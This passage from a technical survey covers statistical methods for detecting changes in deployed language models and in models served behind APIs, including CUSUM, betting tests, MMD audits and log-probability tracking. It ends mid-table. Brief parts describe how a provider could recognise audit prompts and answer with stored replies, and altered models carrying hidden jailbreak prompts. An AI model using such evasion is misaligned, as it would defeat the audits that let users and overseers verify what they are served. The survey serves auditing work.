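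This method's guarantees are much weaker than CUSUM's. Adiga and Tandon prove their accuracy result only for a finished record with one change, and they assume that the ratio estimate is accurate. They leave guarantees for the live version to future work. The method can also report a change at the split itself, probably because the estimator fits chance differences between the two parts, so Adiga and Tandon check each candidate by re-splitting the data there. It can miss changes when the two parts have similar distributions overall, though trying several splits helps.

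Putting an estimated ratio directly into CUSUM can invalidate its bound on false alarms, which requires the ratio to average at most 1 over the reference distribution. The true ratio averages exactly 1, but an estimate may average more, and the errors multiply across observations. If an estimate averages 1.005, the expected product over 1,000 independent observations is about 147 instead of 1.

The true relative density ratio preserves the bound. Its average over the mixture in its denominator is exactly 1 and its average over the current distribution is at least 1, so its average over the reference distribution can't exceed 1. However, detection takes longer. In the three-category example with α = 0.1, the evidence falls from 0.147 to 0.090 nats per reply, and the delay at a threshold of 6.9 rises from 47 to 77 replies. An operator would still need to check an estimated relative ratio on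 fresh reference data.

E-valuator uses a ratio of verifier scores to flag answers that are going wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that when this ratio is estimated, the method's exact guarantee weakens to one that holds with high probability over the calibration sample.

In *Online non-parametric likelihood-ratio estimation by Pearson-divergence functional minimization*, de la Concha, Vayatis and Kalogeratos (2023) update a relative density-ratio estimate as data arrive, taking one gradient step on the RuLSIF loss for each new pair of observations, one from each distribution. Each step adds two kernels to the model, so step t requires about 2t kernel evaluations, or about two million after a million pairs. They prove that the estimate converges to the true ratice when the pairs are independent, but convergence doesn't give an average run length. *Online Centralized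 Non-parametric Change-point Detection via Graph-based Likelihood-ratio Estimation* (2023) instead compares adjacent windows in both directions, as Liu and colleagues did, across a network of streams. It adds up the streams' scores to detect a change, then uses the separate scores to find which streams changed.

Some evidence suggests that learned versions of CUSUM work on language-model data, though for a different task. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) trained a recurrent network to detect the token at which a model starts to hallucinate. With the threshold set for an average run length of 100 tokens, the delay was about 12 tokens in the cases it detected. Accumulating evidence made the delay about 3.4 tokens shorter than using the network's score alone. A monitor for model changes would need to raise false alarms far less often.

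### Cheaper kernel monitors

MMD can also run on a stream, but comparing every pair of observations in two windows is slow. NEWMA, from Keriven, Garreau and Poli (2018), in *NEWMA*, avoids this by turning each observation into a vector Ψ(x) of random features, chosen so that distances between average vectors approximate MMD. It keeps two running averages,

z_t = (1 − Λ)z_{t−1} + ΛΨ(x_t) and z'_t = (1 − λ)z'_{t−1} + λΨ(x_t), with λ < Λ.

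NEWMA keeps two running averages of the stream. One discounts old data faster, so the two move apart after a sudden change. NEWMA raises an alarm when the distance between them exceeds a threshold. It stores no raw data, which is useful when users' conversations are private.

Choosing the threshold is harder. Keriven and colleagues derive a formula for the average run length, but it requires knowing the reference distribution. In practice, they set the threshold from a running mean and standard deviation of the statistic, which doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate. Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (*High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, 2026) also adapt their threshold to the data. They report at least 48% fewer false positives on average than common alternatives, but warn that their threshold doesn't guarantee a rate either, partly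 because overlapping windows share observations.

NEWMA also detects slow changes poorly. Suppose a feature drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per reply, with Λ = 0.02 and λ = 0.01. After 1,000 replies the feature has moved by a full standard deviation, but the two averages are still only 0.05 standard deviations apart.

### Tests by betting

A test by betting measures evidence against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation, under rules that make every bet fair or unfavorable if the null hypothesis is true. If the gambler becomes rich anyway, the null hypothesis is probably false. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, meaning a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when one stops. By Ville's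 inequality, the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 can therefore check every second for years, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

When both distributions are known, the best bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by the density ratio p(x)/p'(x) after each response. If the model has already changed when betting starts and log wealth grows by an average of 0.5 nats per response, wealth reaches 20 times its starting value in about six responses. But if log wealth falls by 0.5 nats per response while the model is normal, the gambler needs about 1,000 responses after the change to recover the losses from 1,000 normal responses.

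Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler at every step and adding up their wealth. If L_t is the factor by which the bet at time t multiplies wealth, the total is

M_t = L_t(M_{t−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0.

Raising an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth, M_t, reaches 1/α keeps the average run length (the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed) at or above 1/α. Using the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total gives CUSUM. The observations don't have to be independent or identically distributed, as long as each bet is fair given the past. Shin and colleagues applied the method to the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no game's margin exceeded 80 points. With α = 0.001, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

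An average run length of 1/α still allows repeated false alarms. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm can give later gamblers smaller stakes, so that all the stakes add up to no more than 1. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table shows the effect on delay at 0.5 nats per response if the gambler who starts at step t receives a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)).

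| Guarantee when nothing changes | Evidence needed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length of at least 1,000 responses | 6.9 nats | 14 responses |
| Average run length of at least 1,000,000 responses | 13.8 nats | 28 responses |
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, change after 1,000 responses | 16.8 nats | 34 responses |
| The same, change after 1,000,000 responses | 30.6 nats | 61 responses |

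A gambler who doesn't know the new distribution has to learn what to bet on, which adds to these delays. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) develops betting tests for two streams that adapt to an unknown difference. For example, the gambler can use past data to choose a function f that seems larger on current data, then bet on f(x) − f(x') for a new observation from each stream. If the two distributions are equal, this difference averages zero whatever f is. A model-behavior audit described later uses this kind of test.

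Often only one stream is available, with a limited sample from before the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces x' with an average of f over this calibration sample. On three real datasets of text or images, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, monitors that learned f during monitoring detected changes faster than those with a fixed f at the same false-alarm level. When a shift was narrow and easy to describe, the fastest monitors used a language model to propose which concepts to track.

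The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration sample, although Zhou and colleagues found that 30 observations were enough in their experiments. That may be too few if false alarms must be very rare, because the average of 30 observations is typically off by 0.18 standard deviations. In principle, a gambler who learned to exploit an error of that size could increase the logarithm of their wealth by about 0.017 nats per response and reach a wealth of 1,000 after some 400 responses, even though the model had not changed.

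Li's experiments suggest that betting tests can be worth using despite their drawbacks. A betting test on the gap between the judge's scores and human ones detected a real switch to a slightly more lenient judge in all 60 runs. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms within its limit but detected the switch only 8% of the time. This comparison covers only one kind of change, so it doesn't show that betting tests are generally more powerful.

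### Daily cycles, conversations and slow drift

Even a monitor with a perfect guarantee against false alarms will raise an alarm every weekend if its reference sample contains only weekdays. Anthropic reported a weekend rise in personal conversations that provides about 0.047 nats of evidence per conversation, so a CUSUM tuned to it would reach a threshold of 6.9 after roughly 150 weekend conversations. Raising the threshold barely helps, because the difference between weekdays and weekends is real.

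An operator can use fixed prompts to check for changes in the model, which removes the traffic cycle. To check for changes in the inputs, the operator can compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, but this leaves little reference data, since four weeks contain only four Saturdays at noon. The operator can also send a sample of live prompts to a stored copy of the old model and compare its answers with the deployed model's. Both sets of answers then follow the same cycle, and Shin and colleagues point out that betting tests on paired streams remain valid when the two streams drift together. The operator has to pay for the extra answers. There seems to be little published evidence on how much any of these remedies reduces false alarms on real language-model traffic.

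Splitting traffic by topic also protects against changes in the topic mix, and it can make the monitor more sensitive. In one of Li's experiments, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic. Separate betting tests for each topic detected it with the same judging budget, even though each needed a higher threshold to account for running several tests.

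Even without a cycle, dependence within conversations can cause false alarms. In the three-category example, three refusals in a row add exactly ln(1000) to the CUSUM total. If refusals come mostly from conversations in which the model refuses ten times, every such conversation will trigger an alarm, even though the overall refusal rate is still 1%.

An operator can treat each conversation as one observation, but detection then takes longer. If both models are available, a better solution is to compute the ratio one turn at a time. The log ratio of a whole sequence is the sum of one-step log ratios, each conditional on what came before, as Chen and colleagues explain in their survey of trajectory density ratios. Language models already give these conditional probabilities. The ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's averages 1 under the old model at every turn, so CUSUM keeps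 its false-alarm guarantee however strongly the turns depend on each other. A density ratio estimated from separate replies doesn't have this property.

Slow drift makes it hard to decide when to replace the reference sample. If the sample is old, months of harmless change in how people use the model will eventually trigger a sensitive test. Updating the sample continuously can hide a harmful change. Suppose half of an updated reference sample comes from after the rise in refusals. The density ratio against that sample is then the relative density ratio with α = 0.5. The evidence falls from 0.147 to 0.016 nats per reply, so the detection delay rises from 47 replies to about 420.

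It therefore makes sense to keep a frozen reference sample alongside a recent one. The recent sample helps detect sudden changes, and the frozen one shows how much the system has changed in total. Operators should replace the recent sample only after checking that the new data are acceptable. Xie adds that operators may need to suspend and rebuild old calibration guarantees after a confirmed change.

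The frozen sample also needs a tolerance, or small harmless differences will eventually set off the alarm. Li's quality monitor looks for scores more than 0.05 below the normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. To tell a worse product from a changed judge, Li also has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Changes in the product can't affect those scores. When Li made the judge stricter, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, when it waited up to 300 steps after a quality alarm for the fixed examples to confirm the cause.

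## Can tests on output text reveal that the model behind an API was altered?

A user who suspects that a provider has altered a model can send it fixed prompts and compare its replies with those of a trusted copy or with earlier replies from the same endpoint. Researchers have tried several two-sample tests, which easily detect a swap for an unrelated model but often miss 8-bit quantization of a small model.

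### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues use a fixed set of prompts to compare a reference model P with the model Q behind an API. The most obvious test would check whether identical replies occur more often within each model's sample than between the two samples. This works for one-word answers but fails on long texts, where exact matches are rare. Suppose two 50-token replies to the same prompt have an 80% chance of agreeing on each token, provided they have agreed so far. They will match completely about once in 70,000 times. An audit with 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt from each model has 4,750 same-prompt pairs to compare, so it will probably contain no matches, whether or not the model has changed.

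Gao and colleagues therefore use MMD with a kernel that gives partial credit. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It is zero for replies to different prompts. If each word is a token, "the drug is safe" and "the drug is dangerous" have a similarity of 3. With this kernel,

MMD² = E_x Σ_i Σ_v [P(y_i = v | x) − Q(y_i = v | x)]²,

where E_x averages over prompts, i runs over positions and v over tokens. The test thus compares how often each token appears at each position, which takes far fewer replies than comparing whole texts.

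This kernel can miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose a model used to answer "aspirin: yes" half the time and "ibuprofen: no" the other half, and now answers "aspirin: no" and "ibuprofen: yes" equally often. Each word is as common at its position as before, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts all shared substrings, which can detect any change given enough data, but it was very slow and had less power at practical sample sizes.

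In the main experiment, each set of prompts contained 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. The references were the full-precision (32-bit) versions of five Llama and Mistral models. The altered versions used 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit weights, or added a watermark, which favors certain tokens so that software can recognize the text. With an average of ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%.

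Power varies widely around that median. The table shows the power for each model, including three that Gao and colleagues added later. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
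| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |

The test was much weaker against 16-bit weights, and its power rose only slowly with more replies. Some tests based on exact matches eventually reached full power against 16-bit weights, so 16-bit and 32-bit models must differ partly in ways that token frequencies at each position don't capture. The test's weakness here matters little in practice, because 16-bit weights are a normal way to serve a model.

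Longer replies weaken the Hamming test less than they weaken the other tests. Gao and colleagues kept the sample at 250 replies and increased the reply length from 1 token to 50. The exact-match tests improved slightly up to 5 tokens and then lost most of their power.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of test. In one set of comparisons, the power to detect 8-bit quantization was 11% with English Wikipedia prompts and 100% with French or Spanish ones. An auditor who used only the English prompts would usually have missed the change.

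The test also detected light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test's power was already above 50%. This held even when the training data were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets. So fine-tuning for one purpose can change a model's writing on unrelated topics, and an auditor doesn't always need to guess what a provider trained the model to do.

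### The 2024 audit

Commercial APIs often return text without showing how it was split into tokens, so Gao and colleagues had to compare replies character by character. Comparing characters reduces the test's power. For 8-bit Llama-3 8B, power fell from 79% to 30%, but it rose to 96% with 50 replies per prompt.

A summer 2024 audit covered 31 endpoints from nine providers, all serving Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, and each endpoint cost less than $1 to test. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The audit is not evidence of how any of these companies serve models today, and one provider, Anyscale, shut down its endpoints during the study. A failure also doesn't identify its cause, which could be quantization, a different sampling setting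 or a bug.

A pass was also weak evidence that a smaller model was unaltered. When Gao and colleagues ran the full audit procedure on their own 8-bit copies, it flagged Llama-3 8B in none of the trials and Llama-3.1 8B in 12%, compared with 100% and 92% for the two 70B models. It flagged 4-bit copies every time. An 8B endpoint that passed was therefore probably not running 4-bit weights of the kind tested, but it could easily have been running 8-bit ones.

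### Why another team found so little power

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same test with the same kind of prompts, 50-token replies and a 5% significance level. The test's power to detect quantized versions of smaller models was below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance.

This conflicts with the 77.4% less than it seems to, because that figure is a median that includes watermarks and 4-bit weights, while Cai and colleagues used 8-bit weights in this experiment. For 8-bit weights, Gao and colleagues also report low power, at 8% for Llama-3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma-2 9B. Both teams found the test much more powerful on 70B models. The two papers seem to disagree only about Llama-3 8B, for which Gao and colleagues report 79%. The teams computed p-values differently, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gao and colleagues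 tried both methods and found similar power.

Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to distinguish the original models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 replies from each. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, even for a 70B Llama model. However, the classifier judges one reply at a time, and replies to different prompts differ far more than replies from two versions of one model. The Hamming test removes that variation by comparing replies to the same prompt, then pools weak evidence from hundreds of replies. A test on 2,000 held-out replies would also usually miss a true accuracy of 51%. The results therefore show that one can't recognize quantization from a single reply, but one may still detect it from a large set of replies.

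Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help either. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned usually named their family and developer, but gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision.

### Ranking each reply against a trusted model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference model to score replies as well as to generate them. A token's rank is its place in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the most probable. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply whose tokens all rank 1 scores 0.

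For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model. They find the share of local replies that score lower than the API's reply, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so over 100 prompts, about ten shares should exceed 0.9. If 25 do, the API is producing unusually many tokens that the local copy ranks low. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures how far the set of shares departs from a uniform distribution.

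The auditor needs only text from the API, but must also have the authentic weights and know the sampling settings, so the test works for open-weight models but not for closed ones. The auditor sends ordinary user prompts, each only once, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognize the audit and answer it with the genuine model.

If a provider serves the altered model only part of the time, every test of this kind loses power, because many replies come from the original model. Zhu and colleagues therefore average each test's power over all shares of altered replies, from none to all. They call this average an AUC, but it isn't the area under the ROC curve. A test that can't tell the two models apart scores about 5%, its false-alarm rate. The table shows the results for quantized models, including those of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores.

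| Altered model | Rank test | Hamming MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.6% |

The rank test did best on 4-bit models, but no test reliably detected 8-bit ones, which supports Cai and colleagues' result. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test probably did worst because it pools scores from all prompts, so differences between prompts hide differences between models.

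The setup of the comparison with MMD somewhat favors the rank test. Both tests used 100 API calls, but the MMD test used only 10 prompts, and Gao and colleagues had found that its power increases with the number of prompts when the number of replies per prompt stays the same. The rank test also used 10,000 local replies. This is reasonable when local computing is cheap, but it means the rank test's advantage doesn't come from the statistic alone.

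Larger alterations were easier to detect. When Zhu and colleagues added hidden jailbreak prompts, the rank test's average power was 86% to 90%, and MMD's was 75% to 82%. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested the rank test against a provider who knows how it works and tries to evade detection.

### When honest providers differ

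Cai and colleagues also argue that two honest deployments of one model can be far apart, so a difference doesn't prove that a provider altered anything. Their example of a large distance is Together.ai, for which they cite Gao and colleagues. But Together.ai's endpoints passed every test in that audit. (Percy Liang, one of its three authors, co-founded the company, which the paper discloses.)

Cai and colleagues reported that replies from APIs and local copies never matched exactly over 100 prompts when both sides always chose the most probable token. Exact matching is a much stricter comparison than a two-sample test, because a tiny numerical difference can decide a near-tie between two tokens and change all the text after it, even if the probabilities are almost the same.

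Later studies support the objection better. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of live APIs, MMD flagged one Mistral endpoint in 100% of trials because the API left out the space at the start of each reply. The Hamming kernel compares characters by position, so one missing character misaligns the whole text. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%. Running the same model on a different type of graphics processor triggered alarms in 8% to 14% of MMD tests and 6% to 9% of rank tests, against a nominal rate of 5%.

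Providers choose their own sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so the null hypothesis should cover every legitimate combination. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 such configurations and set the alarm threshold high enough for all of them. Their test measures how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts one temperature setting to fit the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain extreme. The adjustment removes differences that affect all replies but leaves those caused by a substitute model detectable.

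With 200 requests, the test flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Without the penalty configurations, it would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. When a related model answered 10% of requests, the test's power to detect it on short replies was 33% for a Qwen model and 89% for a Gemma model. Adapted versions of the Hamming and rank tests, calibrated to the same range of configurations, had no power. This comparison comes from the more powerful test's designers and covers only partial substitution, but it shows how much power an auditor can lose by allowing for honest variation.

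The auditor also has to decide which configurations are legitimate, since that determines whether an alarm is correct or false. Gao and colleagues treat 4-bit weights as an alteration. Mei and colleagues count them as legitimate, so 4-bit endpoints passed *API-TAIL* on short replies.

### Word counts, sentiment and short answers

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach that needs no reference weights. They measure features of each text, such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and compare each feature across samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They asked five older OpenAI models to write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. With 8,800 texts per sample, word count and the number of long words clearly separated the models.

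Dima and colleagues also mixed texts from two successive models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. With 11,000 texts per sample, a test on word count detected a change of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time. The rate was this high partly because the newer model's texts were about 2.7 times as long as the older one's, and a quantized copy would rarely change length so much. The researchers also created each mixture by replacing a few texts in the previous one, so the samples they compared shared most of their texts and differed little by chance. With independent samples, the detection rate would probably be closer to 60%.

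With 11,000 texts, a test using a sentence embedding reduced to one number detected a ten-point change in the mixture only half the time, while a test using word count always detected it.

In another test, Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3 70B's system prompt telling the model to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. Sentiment scores on 3,000 book reviews easily revealed the edit. But a similar line about the "brightest and happiest" model also made the reviews less positive on average, so the test could detect an edit but not identify its content.

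Using short answers also avoids the problem of long texts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers, for instance when they are asked to pick a random number. Such answers often repeat, so an auditor can compare their frequencies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares an endpoint with a stored fingerprint of the claimed model and also estimates what share of requests a substitute model answers. Its benchmark covers 16 models from ten families.

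### Density ratios on language-model outputs

A brief literature search found no study that used relative density-ratio estimation to detect changes in a language model's outputs. The closest seems to be Liu and colleagues' work on Twitter data, which used daily counts of keywords in messages written by people.

Density ratios do appear in other work on language models. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) uses density-ratio estimation to train models on human preferences. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) calculates the ratio between a base model and a deployed variant directly from their token log probabilities, as in the earlier CUSUM example with a quantized model. Someone with both sets of weights can do the same instead of estimating the ratio from samples, as long as the calculation matches how the provider samples. RuLSIF would be useful in the harder case where the altered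 model is unknown or closed.

Researchers could fairly easily compare RuLSIF with the Hamming test on the same data, because Gao and colleagues have released about 1.1 million replies from original, quantized and watermarked models and from commercial APIs.

The first difficulty is that a single RuLSIF fit on all the replies would use much of its flexibility on differences between topics. The kernel Gao and colleagues use, which is zero for replies to different prompts, avoids this. But it also makes the entries of the matrix H that link different prompts zero, so the method splits into 25 separate fits with only ten kernels each. An alternative is to subtract from each embedding its prompt's average, taken over old and new replies together, and fit one ratio to all the results. A trial should test both approaches.

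It should also separate the effect of the features from that of the score. RuLSIF on embeddings might beat MMD on strings only because embeddings are better features, so each method needs to run on both. The dozen or so text features in *You've Changed* would also be a good choice, because most of the evidence for RuLSIF comes from data with few dimensions. Researchers could run Hushchyn and Ustyuzhanin's boosted-tree and neural-network versions of RuLSIF on the same features.

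The trial should include alterations that cause rare failures as well as quantization. Quantization can change many token probabilities slightly, which MMD may be well suited to detect. A density-ratio method such as RuLSIF would be better suited to detecting a rise in dangerous answers from 1% to 10%, because it gives more weight to rare outputs. Testing only quantized models could therefore make RuLSIF look worse than it would be for safety monitoring.

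Finally, the researchers would have to measure the false-alarm rate, both when comparing a model with itself and when comparing different honest configurations. They should calibrate each α separately because the estimated ratio depends on α even when the two distributions are equal, as Yamada and colleagues note. They would compute p-values by shuffling replies within each prompt, and 500 runs on unchanged models would measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point.

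Testing live logs would need a further step, because the prompts also change. In *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, Bordino and Berrett (2025) adapt their permutation test to compare outputs given the inputs (here, replies given the prompts). When the density ratio between the two sets of inputs is unknown, they estimate it from part of the data, and their limit on false alarms depends on how accurate that estimate is. Anyone testing live logs would therefore have to check the estimated ratio for prompts before trusting an alarm about replies.

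## How small a model change can be detected, and at what cost?

The tests in the previous section often missed 8-bit quantization of a small model, even with hundreds of replies. Two newer methods detect much smaller changes, sometimes a single step of fine-tuning, and cost a few dollars a year or less. Neither uses density-ratio estimation. Both send very short prompts and use only the first token of each reply.

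### Why identical requests get different answers

The simplest monitor would save a model's reply to one prompt and raise an alarm if the reply changed. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but users can often set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Even then, its replies to the same prompt vary in practice.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines prompted a large Qwen model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

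The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly change a reply.

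When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of the new code took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26, which gives providers a reason not to use it. Providers may also send successive requests to different hardware, which rounds differently.

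Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside random other requests and measured how much the token probabilities varied. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, and more so in larger batches. The pattern was similar for four models and four types of chip.

A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by g, the higher-scoring one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Changing g by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. Near-ties are therefore the most sensitive to both rounding and real changes in the model.

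### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues treat the log probabilities that an endpoint returns as noisy measurements and compare their averages. Their method, log probability tracking, works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this N times in the reference period and N times now.
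3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list.
4. Average each token's log probability within each sample.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. This is the test statistic.
6. Get a p-value from a permutation test.

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the reference period and now have −0.56, −1.10 and −3.08. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08, so the statistic is 0.08.

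Log probabilities show changes that are not visible in the text. If the logit of a very unlikely token falls by 0.1, its log probability also falls by about 0.1, even though the token almost never appears in a reply. As with Model Equality Testing, the prompt doesn't have to be related to the change, because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the AUC with the longest was only about one percentage point higher than with the shortest.

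### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change their method could detect. For each model, they made 58 altered versions by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps with one conversation per step, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. Some versions were fine-tuned with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

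One study compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a test that tracks a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each test used ten replies per prompt from each version of the model.

| Method | AUC | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
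| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. With only five models, the 95% confidence intervals for log probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap considerably.

The yearly costs correspond to one reply per prompt per hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At that rate, collecting the ten new replies for a full test takes ten hours. An operator who wanted to run a full test every hour would pay ten times as much, which is still only about $1.40 a year for log probability tracking.

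Log probability tracking did best on the smallest changes. It kept an AUC of at least 0.9 when the researchers removed one weight in 1,024. The algebra test reached that level only when they removed one in 16, and Model Equality Testing only when they removed half. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less per step than ordinary fine-tuning does. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

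TinyChange contains no quantized models, so these results don't directly show how well the method would detect the 8-bit copies that text-based tests missed. Quantization rounds every weight, which is somewhat like adding random noise, so the results on noise are encouraging. The benchmark also provides little evidence about models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Tracking 189 endpoints

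Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it. Each set covers a full day, so a daily cycle in server load affects both sets about equally.

They reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. They used this rule instead of p-values. The 1.0 threshold is quite strict, because a difference of 1 in log probability means that a token has become 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule would miss many of the small changes that the method detected in TinyChange.

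The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The rate ranged from 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints were monitored for a combined 6.9 years.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 alarms may therefore be false, and the researchers can't estimate how many real changes the rule missed.

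The method also depends on providers continuing to offer log probabilities cheaply. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring that requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter allow at least 16 output tokens. If the model used all 16, the yearly cost would rise from $0.14 to about $1.70. A provider could also recognize the letter "x" as a test and return stored answers, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could seriously damage its reputation if discovered.

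### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

Temperature makes these prompts useful. The model divides its logits by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so with two plausible tokens the higher-scoring one has probability

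p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

At a low temperature, even a tiny gap g gives one token almost all the probability. If a model change turns a tie into a gap of 0.02, p rises from 50% to only 50.5% at T = 1, but to 88% at T = 0.01.

Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio. With two plausible tokens, its square is

p(1 − p)(Δg)²/T² per reply,

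where Δg is the change in the gap. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ and the ratio grows without limit as T falls. If they are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially and the ratio falls to zero. The table shows how many replies a tester would need to detect a 0.02 increase in the gap with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, if they already knew the original probabilities.

| Temperature | Tokens originally tied | Original gap of 1 |
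|---|---|---|
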